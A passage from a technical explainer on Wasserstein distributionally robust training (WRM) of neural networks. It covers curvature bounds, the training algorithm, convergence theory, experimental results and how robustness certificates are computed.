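A proven value of $L$ has to hold at every possible input, and one can derive it from the weights alone. Take a network with one hidden layer and the output score $s(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation and the vectors $w_j$ are the rows of a matrix $W$. Differentiating twice gives

$$\nabla^2 s(x) = W^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(v_j\,\sigma''(w_j\cdot x + b_j)\big)\,W.$$

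The spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Since $W$ appears twice, the curvature of the score is at most

$$\|W\|^2 \cdot \max_j|v_j| \cdot \max_t|\sigma''(t)|.$$

With tanh units, a spectral norm of 3 and a largest output weight of 1, this is $9 \times 1 \times 0.77 \approx 6.9$.

The loss also adds curvature. In a two-class problem where $s$ is the log-odds of the correct label, cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. Its slope is at most 1 in absolute value, and its second derivative is at most 1/4. If the slope of the score never exceeds $G$, the chain rule gives $L \le 6.9 + G^2/4$. With four hidden units and output weights of 1 or $-1$, $G$ is at most $3 \times 2 = 6$, so $L$ is at most 15.9 and any $\gamma$ above 8 is safe.

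In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) tightened the bound on the score for one hidden layer by taking the most extreme value of $\sigma''$ for each unit separately and then computing the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the resulting matrices. A unit with large input weights and a tiny output weight then contributes little, whereas the simple product combines the largest input weights with the largest output weight, even if they belong to different units.

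For deeper networks, Farnia and colleagues use a formula that covers the loss as well. With $d$ weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_d$,

$$L \le \Big(\prod_{i=1}^d \|W_i\|\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\prod_{j=1}^i \|W_j\|.$$

It assumes that the activation, the loss and their first derivatives all change at a rate of at most 1. If every matrix has the same spectral norm, the bound grows as follows.

| Weight matrices | Norm 1 | Norm 2 | Norm 3 |
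|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 24 | 108 |
| 3 | 3 | 112 | 1,053 |
| 4 | 4 | 480 | 9,720 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,984 | 88,209 |

These numbers are large compared with the penalties used in practice. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* uses $\gamma \approx 0.37$ to train its MNIST network, which has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Even if each layer had norm 1, the formula would give $L \le 4$, and $\gamma$ would have to exceed 2.

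Much of the growth comes from the bound rather than the networks. The product of norms is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. The bound also assumes the largest slope and the largest second derivative at every unit, but a tanh unit's slope is largest at zero, where its second derivative is zero. Singla and Feizi compared their bound for deep networks with the largest Hessian eigenvalues at MNIST test images and found that the gap widened with depth. When they used curvature to certify individual images, the average certified radius in ordinarily trained sigmoid networks fell from 0.485 with one hidden layer to 0.0045 with three. CROWN, a method that bounds slopes instead of curvature, gave 0.284 and 0.195 on the same networks, which suggests that the curvature bound caused most of the drop.

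Singla and Feizi kept the bound small by adding it to the training loss as a penalty, then tested whether they could find the provably worst perturbation of length 0.5. Like WRM's, their search subtracts a multiple of the squared distance and uses only multiples high enough to guarantee a single peak. The search fails if even the lowest permitted multiple keeps the perturbation shorter than 0.5.

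| Hidden layers | Curvature penalty in training | Accuracy | Images with a provably worst perturbation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 98.77% | 5.05% |
| 1 | yes | 98.30% | 100% |
| 2 | no | 98.52% | 0% |
| 2 | yes | 97.60% | 100% |
| 3 | no | 98.22% | 0% |
| 3 | yes | 95.24% | 100% |

The drop in accuracy grew from half a percentage point to three points as the networks got deeper, although the weight on the curvature penalty also increased with depth. Hard-budget adversarial training is no substitute for the penalty, since Singla and Feizi found high curvature in networks trained that way too.

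Farnia and colleagues limit the spectral norms directly, by scaling down any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen $\beta$ so that its norm equals $\beta$. One can then compute $L$ from the formula and set $\gamma$ before training starts. They estimate each norm by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose in turn until the vector settles on the direction that the matrix stretches most. The weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per step is enough if it starts from the previous step's vector. A short run can underestimate the norm, so a proof needs a more careful computation at the end. In their tests, the limits raised the adversarial test accuracy of a WRM-trained AlexNet, an image classifier, by four percentage points on CIFAR-10.

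Tight limits on layer norms can also make a network less expressive. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, explain that a layer of norm at most 1 can shrink but not enlarge the gradients passing back through it, so a deep network ends up much flatter than the limits allow. They use layers that preserve gradient length instead. For fully connected networks, the earlier work they build on combines orthogonal weight matrices with GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs in groups. This prevents the gradients from shrinking, but GroupSort has kinks wherever two inputs tie, which violates the smoothness condition that WRM needs.

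In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) propagate a curvature bound through the network layer by layer and can also use it as a training penalty. They demonstrated the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Checking the Hessian at training points

In their experiments, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi checked whether the penalized problem was strongly concave at each training point, rather than deriving a value of $L$. They computed the Hessian of the loss at each point. With squared distance, the problem is strongly concave there if the largest Hessian eigenvalue is below $2\gamma$. This held for 98% of the MNIST training data at their main setting.

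The check can be done without computing all $784^2$, or about 615,000, entries of an MNIST Hessian. Automatic differentiation can multiply the Hessian by a vector in a small multiple of the time it takes to compute a gradient, and a method like power iteration can find the largest eigenvalue from such products. The check works for any twice-differentiable architecture and avoids the looseness of a bound computed as a product over layers.

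However, it measures curvature only at the points it visits. For the loss $1 + \tanh(10x)$, with a training point at $x_0 = -0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the second derivative at $x_0$ is about 0.04, far below the limit of 2, so the point passes. But the second derivative reaches 77 between $x_0$ and zero. Gradient ascent from $x_0$ moves the input by about 0.001 and stops, returning a surrogate near 0. The true maximizer is near $x = 0.17$, which gives a surrogate of 1.49.

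A proof needs only a bound on the curvature near each input. If the slope of the loss never exceeds $G$, the maximizer lies within $G/(2\gamma)$ of $x_0$, so the curvature needs to stay below $2\gamma$ only inside that ball. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) similarly relates a classifier's robustness at an input to the size of the Hessian in a ball around it. Singla and Feizi computed proven local bounds for networks with one hidden layer, which raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.58 in ordinarily trained networks. A straightforward extension to deeper networks brought no significant improvement, because a deeper network's Hessian multiplies first and second derivatives from different layers.

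### Smoothing the loss with noise

Averaging a bounded loss over Gaussian noise added to the input makes it smooth, even if the network uses ReLU. The resulting $L$ depends on the amount of noise and the range of the loss, not on the weights or depth. Singla and Feizi prove a bound of this type for randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by averaging over noisy copies of it.

This route avoids the loose products and the gaps between training points. However, a program can only estimate the average from a finite sample of noisy copies, so each gradient step requires many passes through the network and has sampling error. The guarantee applies to the averaged loss, so it doesn't automatically hold for the network run without noise.

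### How a wrong value of $L$ shows itself

If the estimate of $L$ is too high, the guarantees still hold, but the penalty is higher than necessary, which makes the achieved budget $\hat\rho$ small. In the extreme case, WRM becomes almost the same as ordinary training.

An estimate of $L$ that is too low is more serious, but it can sometimes be detected during the search. Searches for the same input may end at different points depending on where they start, or may push inputs to the edge of the pixel range. Comparing step lengths is a more direct test. With step size $1/(2\gamma)$ and no clipping, each step should be at most $L/(2\gamma)$ times as long as the one before. If $\gamma$ equals the assumed $L$ and a step is 0.8 times as long as the previous one, the true constant is at least 1.6 times the assumed value.

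Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi saw a milder effect on MNIST, where robustness improved less and less as they lowered $\gamma$. They considered this consistent with their theory, in which gradient ascent doesn't reliably solve the adversary's problem when the penalty is low.

The tanh example would show none of these signs, because its search converges at once and searches from nearby starting points give the same result. Only a different attack, such as one that starts far from the original input, could reveal the problem. If such an attack stays within the budget and produces a higher average loss than the claimed certificate allows on the same data, the certificate is false.

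## Running the training and testing the result

With a smooth activation and a penalty $\gamma$ above $L/2$, gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation of each input. WRM adds this search to ordinary stochastic gradient descent and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

### One training step

Each step of the algorithm in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* has three parts.

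1. Draw an example $(x_t, y_t)$ at random from the training data.
2. Start at $x = x_t$ and climb the penalized loss by repeating
$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\big[\nabla_x\ell(\theta_t; x, y_t) - 2\gamma(x - x_t)\big].$$
3. Call the final point $\hat x_t$ and update the parameters there:
$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_t\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_t; \hat x_t, y_t).$$

Here $\eta$ and $\alpha_t$ are step sizes. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi ran 15 ascent steps per example in their experiments. If the parameters must stay in a permitted set, the program projects them back into it after each update.

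The penalty has zero slope at the clean input, so the first ascent step follows the gradient of the loss alone. In later steps, the penalty pulls the point back towards $x_t$ in proportion to its distance from $x_t$. Hard-budget adversarial training instead moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region whenever it leaves. Converting a hard-budget program to WRM therefore means changing only the inner loop. WRM also doesn't need random starting points, because ascent on a strongly concave problem reaches the same maximizer from any start.

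In a simple TensorFlow implementation, WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training methods. A rough count of operations gives a similar figure. An ordinary update runs the network forward once and backward twice, once for the activations and once for the weights. An ascent step skips the backward pass for the weights, so it takes about two thirds as much computation. Fifteen ascent steps plus the final update therefore take about as much computation as 11 ordinary updates.

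### Why the update can treat the perturbed input as fixed

Changing the parameters $\theta$ changes both the loss at the perturbed input and where the adversary moves that input. Step 3 accounts only for the first effect, but it still gives the exact gradient of the surrogate $\phi_\gamma$ if $\hat x_t$ is the true maximizer.

Write $f(\theta, x)$ for the loss minus the penalty and $x^*(\theta)$ for its maximizer. By the chain rule,

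$$\nabla_\theta\phi_\gamma = \nabla_\theta f(\theta, x^*) + \Big(\frac{\partial x^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_x f(\theta, x^*).$$

At an interior maximum $\nabla_x f$ is zero, so the second term vanishes. The penalty doesn't contain $\theta$, so the first term is $\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta; x^*, y)$. This is the envelope theorem.

The steep input from the earlier example shows how small the neglected effect of the adversary's reaction is. Treat its slope $s$ as a trainable parameter, with $\gamma = L = 1$. The adversary moves the input by $\delta = s$, and the part of the surrogate that depends on $s$ is $s^2/2$. If $s$ rises from 1 to 1.1, this part rises from 0.5 to 0.605. It would have risen to 0.6 if the displacement had stayed at 1, so the adversary's reaction adds only 0.005. The reaction's share of the change goes to zero as the parameter step shrinks.

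The argument needs a unique maximizer that varies smoothly with $\theta$, which strong concavity guarantees. Without strong concavity, two distant peaks can tie for the maximum. A tiny change in $\theta$ then switches the maximizer from one peak to the other, and the surrogate has a kink at the tie, where it is not differentiable.

### How fast training converges

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so no general theorem promises that training finds the best network. The usual goal is a stationary point, where the gradient of the objective is zero. For WRM the objective is the average surrogate $F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; x, y)]$. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proved a bound on its gradient over $T$ training steps. With squared Euclidean cost, it reads

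$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2}{2\gamma-L}\,\epsilon \;+\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta}{T}}.$$

The paper writes $\gamma - L$ in place of $2\gamma - L$, because it allows any 1-strongly convex cost. The other symbols are:

- $\epsilon$, the amount by which the value at $\hat x_t$ may fall short of the true maximum
- $L_{\theta x}$, a bound on how fast the parameter gradient changes as the input moves
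- $\sigma^2$, a bound on the variance of the gradient from one random example
- $\Delta$, the gap between the starting value of $F$ and its lowest possible value
- $L_\phi$, the smoothness constant of the surrogate in the parameters, which also grows as $\gamma$ approaches $L/2$.

The second term shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on smooth nonconvex problems. The left-hand side averages squared gradient lengths, so taking a hundred times as many steps cuts the bound on the typical gradient length by a factor of about three.

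The first term does not shrink with $T$, so removing it takes more ascent steps rather than longer training. By strong concavity, a point within $\epsilon$ of the maximum value lies within squared distance $2\epsilon/(2\gamma-L)$ of the maximizer. Multiplying this distance by $L_{\theta x}^2$ bounds the squared error in the parameter gradient. Lowering the penalty $\gamma$ from $L$ to $0.55L$ multiplies the first term by ten for the same $\epsilon$. It also slows the inner search, which makes a small $\epsilon$ harder to reach.

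The theorem assumes that its smoothness constants hold for every value of the parameters. A network with several layers cannot satisfy this, since larger weights give it more curvature and the algorithm does not limit the weights by default. The theorem therefore applies to real training only while the weights stay in a region where the constants hold. Limiting the layer norms, as Farnia and colleagues do, is one way to keep the weights there.

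### Penalizing the largest pixel change

Many attacks limit the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any pixel. WRM's theory does not cover the square of this norm as a transport cost, because that cost doesn't curve in every direction. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also notes that WRM's guarantee does not hold for this norm.

Gradient ascent works badly in practice too, because each step pulls back only the most changed pixels while the loss gradient pushes hundreds outward.

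Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi replaced plain ascent with a proximal algorithm, which handles the loss and the penalty in separate half-steps. The first half-step moves the input up the loss gradient with step size $\eta$ and ignores the penalty. Let $d$ be the total displacement from the clean input after this move. The second half-step looks for a displacement $u$ that stays close to $d$ but has a smaller maximum norm:

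$$\min_u\; \gamma\eta\,\|u\|_\infty^2 + \tfrac12\|u-d\|_2^2.$$

The solution cuts every entry of $d$ larger than some threshold $\beta$ down to $\beta$ and keeps its sign. The threshold satisfies

$$\sum_{i:\,|d_i|>\beta}(|d_i|-\beta) = 2\gamma\eta\,\beta,$$

and a program can find it by sorting the entries. Suppose that $d = (0.5,\, 0.3,\, -0.1)$ and $2\gamma\eta = 2$. Then $\beta = 0.2$, since the amounts cut off, 0.3 and 0.1, add up to $2\times0.2$. The new displacement is $(0.2,\, 0.2,\, -0.1)$. A single step thus pulls back both large entries, where a gradient step on the penalty would have affected only the first.

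If $j$ entries exceed the threshold, then $\beta$ is their sum divided by $2\gamma\eta + j$. The paper's closed formula has $1 + 2\gamma\eta j$ as the divisor instead. This agrees with the paper's derivation only in special cases, so an implementation should solve the equation above.

When every entry exceeds the threshold, the update moves each pixel by $\beta$ in the direction of its accumulated displacement. This resembles repeating Goodfellow and colleagues' sign attack, except that the attack uses only the sign of the current gradient. The algorithm solves the second half-step exactly, but the method is a heuristic because the overall problem can have many local maxima.

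### Ring data and MNIST

Besides comparing ELU with ReLU, the experiment on points in the plane compared WRM with ordinary training and with FGM training, which moves each input by one gradient step, here of length $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$. The points came from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the true boundary was a circle of radius $\sqrt2$ around the origin. Removing all points at distances between about 1.09 and 1.84 from the origin left a wide gap between the two classes. With $\gamma = 2$, the adversary's problem was strongly concave at the training points for the ELU network.

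About 70% of the points belong to the inner class, so the adversary gains most by pushing inner points outward. WRM therefore placed the boundary farther out than ordinary training and FGM did, with both activations. The boundaries from those two methods were lopsided.

On MNIST, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi trained an ELU network with WRM and compared it with networks trained by ordinary training, FGM, an iterated version of FGM (IFGM), and PGM, their name for projected gradient descent. The last three methods trained against Euclidean perturbations of radius $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$. All five networks classified at least 99% of the clean test images correctly, so robust training at this strength had little effect on clean accuracy.

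The test images were then attacked with PGM, limiting either the Euclidean length of the change or the largest pixel change. Every adversarially trained network made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and the WRM network made the fewest. FGM and IFGM attacks gave the same ranking. WRM's lead is somewhat surprising, because PGM attacks limit the change to each image separately, and PGM training prepares for that threat while WRM training does not.

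A second test applied WRM's own adversary to all five networks at the same penalty and measured how far it moved the test images. For small moves, the displacement is roughly the length of the loss gradient divided by $2\gamma$, so the average squared displacement indicates how steep the loss is near the data. This average differed by orders of magnitude between the training methods and was lowest for WRM at nearly every penalty. When the penalty was lowered until a network misclassified an image, WRM's mistakes usually looked reasonable to a person. For example, a perturbed 8 that the WRM network classified as a 3 looked like a 3.

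A shallow loss can also cause gradient attacks to miss misclassified inputs, because an attack with a fixed number of steps may stall if the slope near an image is tiny. This is unlikely here for small perturbations, since the penalized problem was strongly concave at 98% of the training points. At larger radii, the measured error rates are only lower bounds, and all the attacks in the paper follow gradients.

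WRM no longer had a clear advantage over the other methods at a larger training budget, with the penalty halved to about 0.18. Strong concavity also failed at more than 10% of the training points. WRM was also compared with networks trained on maximum-norm perturbations, whose radius was set to the average largest pixel change made by WRM's adversary. With a small training budget, WRM matched these networks. With a large one, it did better on clean images and against imperceptible attacks in both norms, but worse against large attacks, especially in the maximum norm. The version of WRM that uses the proximal heuristic showed a similar pattern.

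These comparisons cover two training strengths, and the competing methods always used a radius derived from WRM's. They show which method does better when the adversaries move inputs by similar amounts during training, but not how WRM would compare with a method tuned for the attack being tested.

### Tests beyond MNIST

All the image experiments in the original paper use MNIST, and few independent tests of WRM exist on harder data. Farnia and colleagues used norm limits to raise the robust accuracy of a WRM-trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but they were trying to improve WRM rather than rank it against other defences.

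*Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) compares its method directly with WRM. The method trains a second neural network to move the inputs, while WRM runs a new gradient search for each one. The second network is trained to maximize the average loss minus a squared-distance penalty, and training alternates between it and the classifier. The paper reports an empirical benefit over WRM. In theory, any benefit should be small when the penalty is high, because WRM's search is then nearly exact.

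More recent work on Wasserstein training mostly uses other baselines. For example, *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) compares its method with hard-budget adversarial training and two newer distributional methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* reports fine-tuning five networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, for at most 20 epochs on CIFAR-10.

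The choice of attack matters as much as the dataset. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, observed that papers that motivated their training with distributional adversaries then tested it with attacks that limit the change to each image separately. They built an attack with one limit shared across the whole test set. With Euclidean distance and a limit on average squared distance, it moves each image a distance proportional to the length of its loss gradient, much as WRM's adversary does at a high penalty. Its loss function is zero for images that the network already misclassifies, so the attack leaves them unchanged.

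Sharing the budget makes an attack far stronger. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) tested a published robust network for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the network's accuracy under one of the attacks, with distances in the maximum norm and a radius of 8/255 throughout.

| What must stay within the radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73.85% |
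| The change to every image | 39.43% |
| The root-mean-square change over all images | 14.70% |
| The average change over all images | 1.86% |

A weaker distributional attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. In the root-mean-square case, applying the existing W-PGD attack directly left accuracy at 24.59%, about ten points too high. Distributional attacks would be a suitable test for WRM, which trains against an adversary that also shares its budget across images. There appears to be no published test of a WRM-trained network on CIFAR-10 or larger data with either these attacks or AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks that limit each image separately. Claims that WRM matches other defences therefore rest mainly on MNIST results.

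### Balancing a pole under changed physics

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi also applied the penalty to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In the cart-pole task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. An episode ends after 400 steps, or earlier if the pole falls too far or the cart moves too far from its starting point. The reward at each step is $e^{-|\beta|}$, where $\beta$ is now the pole's angle from the vertical.

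The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the total reward expected from each action in each state. After every move, the agent adjusts one entry using the reward and the value of the state it reached. In the robust version, an adversary first replaces that state with a nearby worse one. In principle, the adversary minimizes the sum of the reward, the expected future reward, and $\gamma$ times the transport cost. The experiment left out the future reward, so the adversary only tilted the pole a little farther from vertical, by about $e^{-|\beta|}/(2\gamma)$.

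The experiment compared an ordinary agent with a robust one, both trained under the original physics. The tests doubled or halved the pole's mass and length, and multiplied or divided gravity by five. The table gives the average episode length over 1,000 trials, with standard errors.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 ± 0.1 | 400.0 ± 0.0 |
| Light pole, long pole or weak gravity | 400.0 ± 0.0 | 400.0 ± 0.0 |
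| Heavy pole | 150.1 ± 4.7 | 334.0 ± 3.7 |
| Short pole | 245.2 ± 4.8 | 400.0 ± 0.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 ± 2.3 | 398.5 ± 0.3 |

The gains are large and occur exactly where the system is less stable than in training, plausibly because the adversary's extra tilt acts like a faster fall of the pole. The robust agent also learned faster under the original physics, which the authors tentatively attribute to better exploration.

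No certificate covers these results, because the distributional bound applies to the average loss on populations near a fixed one, and an agent's actions determine which states it meets. The comparison also doesn't include another robust method. The size of the perturbations depends on the agent's behaviour, so there was no matching radius at which to train one.

### Later uses under distribution shift

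The cart-pole agent faced conditions that had changed since training, and later work has used the penalized objective to handle such changes in images and financial data. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) aims to train a network on images from one source so that it works on sources it has never seen, such as street scenes in a different season. Pixel distance measures such changes poorly, because colouring a grey digit alters many pixels without changing the digit. The paper therefore defines the transport cost as half the squared distance between the activations in the network's last hidden layer.

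Volpi and colleagues alternate between training the network and perturbing examples. After each perturbation phase, they add the perturbed copies to the dataset and keep the originals. The next phase starts from the latest copies, so examples can move far over several rounds even though each round uses a high penalty. Since nobody knows in advance how different the new source will be, they trained several networks with different penalties and, for each test image, used the network with the highest confidence score. They report better performance on a range of unseen domains in digit recognition and in labelling the contents of street scenes.

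Most of the theory no longer applies to this version. Two images with identical activations have zero transport cost between them, so the adversary can move from one to the other without penalty. Volpi and colleagues can prove that the cost is strongly convex in the input only for special cases such as linear networks. The cost also now depends on the parameters, so the exact gradient of the surrogate would include a term from the penalty. Volpi and colleagues omit this term, updating with only the gradient of the loss, and call the procedure heuristic.

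*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) studies models whose deployment changes the data. A bank's scoring rule, for example, gives loan applicants a reason to adjust whatever the rule measures. The bank then retrains on the new applicants' data, and applicants adjust again. The aim is a stable model, one that is optimal for the population it produces. Wang and colleagues use WRM's surrogate with a penalty that may vary with the model, and include the resulting extra term in the gradient.

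They proved that repeated retraining approaches a stable model at a linear rate, so the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. This is much faster than $1/\sqrt T$, but it requires that the population not react too strongly to the model and that the loss be strongly convex in the parameters, which excludes neural networks. Inexact maximization again leaves an error that more rounds can't remove.

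Their simulation used a public credit dataset and a logistic regression model, and let applicants change three of their recorded features. After the applicants adapted, the robust model was more accurate than the ordinary one at every nonzero level of adaptation tested. With no adaptation, the ordinary model was more accurate. The applicants followed a fixed formula, so the result does not show how real borrowers would behave.

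### Smoothing the inner maximum

All the penalized methods so far look for one worst point per input. An alternative is to draw many candidate points and average over them in a way that favours the worst. Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, analyses this approach. For a fixed penalty, it replaces the surrogate with

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\exp\frac{\ell(\theta; z_j)-\gamma\,c(z_0,z_j)}{\tau}\Big),$$

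where $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are random samples and $\tau$ is a smoothing parameter. The gradient of this expression is a weighted average of the parameter gradients at the samples. Training with added noise would weight all samples equally, but here the weight grows exponentially with the loss minus the penalty. As $\tau$ falls, the worst sample receives nearly all the weight.

The method needs neither gradient ascent nor a high penalty, so it can handle a loss with many peaks. It can also adjust the penalty $\gamma$ during training to suit a chosen budget, whereas WRM fixes it. Le proved that, with infinitely many samples, squared Euclidean cost and a sufficiently smooth loss, the error in the objective is at most a constant times $\tau|\log\tau|$. Reducing $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts this bound by a factor of five.

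High-dimensional inputs are the main difficulty. The error bound assumes that the sampling distribution puts a probability of at least $ar^d$ within any small distance $r$ of each point in a bounded region, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $a$ is a constant. For an MNIST image $d = 784$, so halving $r$ divides this lower bound by $2^{784}$. Samples drawn without regard to the loss would almost never land near the worst perturbation. Le's paper is theoretical and leaves the design of better samplers to other work.

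The smoothed value is also unsuitable as a certificate, which must be at or above the surrogate. An average over samples can't exceed the true maximum, even with exponential weights, so the smoothed value is always at or below the surrogate it replaces. It can still be used to guide training.

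## Computing the certificate

A distributional certificate requires an upper bound on the robust surrogate for every input in a sample. Gradient ascent approaches the surrogate from below, but the strong-concavity bound turns its result into an upper bound if the smoothness constant $L$ is proven. Extending the bound from the sample to the population requires another term, which causes most of the difficulty.

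### The procedure

The user fixes the trained network and a penalty $\gamma > L/2$, then takes four steps.

1. Run gradient ascent on the penalized loss from each input $x_i$, as in training. Call the final point $\hat x_i$ and the gradient that remains there $g_i = \nabla_x\ell(\theta;\hat x_i,y_i) - 2\gamma(\hat x_i - x_i)$.
2. Compute an upper bound on the surrogate:
$$U_i = \ell(\theta;\hat x_i,y_i) - \gamma\|\hat x_i-x_i\|^2 + \frac{\|g_i\|^2}{2(2\gamma-L)}.$$
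3. Average the $U_i$ over all inputs and add $\gamma\rho$.
4. Add a statistical term for the difference between the sample and the population.

The last part of $U_i$ corrects for stopping the ascent early. For the steep input from the earlier example, with slope 1 and $\gamma = L = 1$, the surrogate exceeds the original loss by 0.5. After three ascent steps of size $1/(2\gamma)$, the displacement is 0.875 and the penalized loss has risen by 0.492. The remaining gradient is 0.125, so the correction is $0.125^2/2 \approx 0.008$, which brings the total to 0.5. The result is exact because this loss has curvature $L$ everywhere, and it would be slightly too high for a less curved loss.

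More steps soon make the correction negligible. When $\gamma = L$, each step shrinks it at least fourfold, so fifteen steps shrink it at least a billionfold.

Pixel limits need some care. If the search pushes a pixel against the edge of its range, the gradient there never goes to zero, and the correction stays large however long the search runs. The remedy is to replace the correction by

$$\sum_j\max_{u_j}\Big\{g_{ij}u_j - \tfrac{2\gamma-L}{2}u_j^2\Big\},$$

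where $u_j$ ranges over the changes that keep pixel $j$ valid. A black pixel that the loss gradient would make blacker still then contributes nothing. This matters on MNIST, where most of each image is black.

The corrections also bound the precision lost in the search. Suppose moving the sample to the points $\hat x_i$ has average transport cost $\tilde\rho$. The moved sample is then an attack within budget $\tilde\rho$, so its average loss is a lower bound on the worst case for the sample. The upper bound from step 3 at the same budget equals that average loss plus the average correction, so it exceeds the worst case by at most the average correction.

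The certificate requires an $L$ that provably holds around every input, such as a bound from the layer norms. If $L$ comes from Hessians at the data points, the result is only an estimate. With 15 ascent steps per input, certifying 10,000 images takes only about as much work as 1.7 passes of ordinary training over the 60,000 MNIST training images.

### Choosing the penalty for a given budget

Training uses one fixed $\gamma$, but the certificate can use any value above $L/2$. In the two-input example, the achieved budget at $\gamma = 1$ was 0.505. For a smaller budget of 0.05, each value of $\gamma$ gives a different bound on the rise in average loss.

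| $\gamma$ | $\gamma\rho$ | Average rise in the surrogate | Bound on the rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.2525 | 0.3025 |
| 1.5 | 0.0750 | 0.1263 | 0.2013 |
| 2.09 | 0.1045 | 0.0794 | 0.1839 |
| 3 | 0.1500 | 0.0505 | 0.2005 |
| 5 | 0.2500 | 0.0281 | 0.2781 |

Keeping the training penalty makes the bound about 64% higher than it needs to be. At $\gamma = 1$, the bound would still allow a rise of 0.2525 with a budget of zero, where the true rise is zero.

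The best penalty $\gamma$ is easy to find because the slope of the bound in $\gamma$ is $\rho - \hat\rho(\gamma)$, where $\hat\rho(\gamma)$ is the budget achieved at that penalty. A few rounds of bisection bring $\hat\rho(\gamma)$ to the target $\rho$, unless $\rho$ is so large that the best $\gamma$ lies below $L/2$.

A cruder version needs no ascent at all. Setting $\hat x_i = x_i$ in step 2 gives $U_i = \ell(\theta;x_i,y_i) + \|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\|^2/(2(2\gamma-L))$. Let $G$ be the root-mean-square length of the input gradients. The best penalty is then $\gamma = \tfrac12(L + G/\sqrt\rho)$, and the worst-case rise in average loss on the sample is at most

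$$G\sqrt\rho + \tfrac12 L\rho.$$

In the example, $G = 0.711$, and the formula gives $0.159 + 0.025 = 0.184$. The first term is the familiar gradient approximation. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, points out that this approximation is not a true upper bound, and it is too low here. Adding $\tfrac12L\rho$ makes it an upper bound. Running the search still helps when the curvature of the loss near the data is below $L$, because the $U_i$ are then closer to the true surrogates.

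Chu's own certificate requires neither smoothness nor differentiability, so it also covers ReLU networks. It uses the largest rise in loss from moving any one training input by at most $t$. The bound is the height at $\rho$ of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the plot of this rise against $t^2$. In the two-input example, the steep input determines the curve, and the bound at a budget of 0.05 is 0.249. This is looser than 0.184 because the method treats every input as if it were the most sensitive. For a real network, the largest rise is hard to compute, so Chu bounds it layer by layer.

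### From the training sample to the population

Theorem 3 of *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* extends the bound to the population $P_0$. It assumes that the loss stays between $-M$ and $M$ for all parameters and inputs. Cross-entropy has no upper limit in general, so this requires bounded weights and inputs. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of $n$ training examples $z_i$, the following holds for all $\theta$, $\rho\ge0$ and $\gamma\ge0$ at once:

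$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i) + \epsilon_n(t).$$

Duality gives the same bound with the population average of the surrogate in place of the sample average. The term $\epsilon_n(t)$ only accounts for the difference between these two averages. This difference does not depend on the budget $\rho$, so the user may choose $\rho$ after seeing the data.

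Because training chose $\theta$ using the same examples, the theorem has to hold for every $\theta$. The proof uses a covering number, the smallest number of networks one must list so that every network in the class has a loss within some tolerance of a listed network's loss at every input. If two losses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, so do their surrogates. The adversary's search over all distributions therefore does not increase the complexity of the class, and the rate is the same as for ordinary training.

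The published proof explicitly covers all $\theta$ but not all $\gamma$. Someone who tries several values of $\gamma$ can avoid this issue by dividing the permitted failure probability among them.

As with any distribution, the duality bound for the sample is exact at the achieved budget. Let $\hat P_n$ be the distribution that places mass $1/n$ on each training example, and let $\hat\rho_n$ be the achieved budget on the training data. Then

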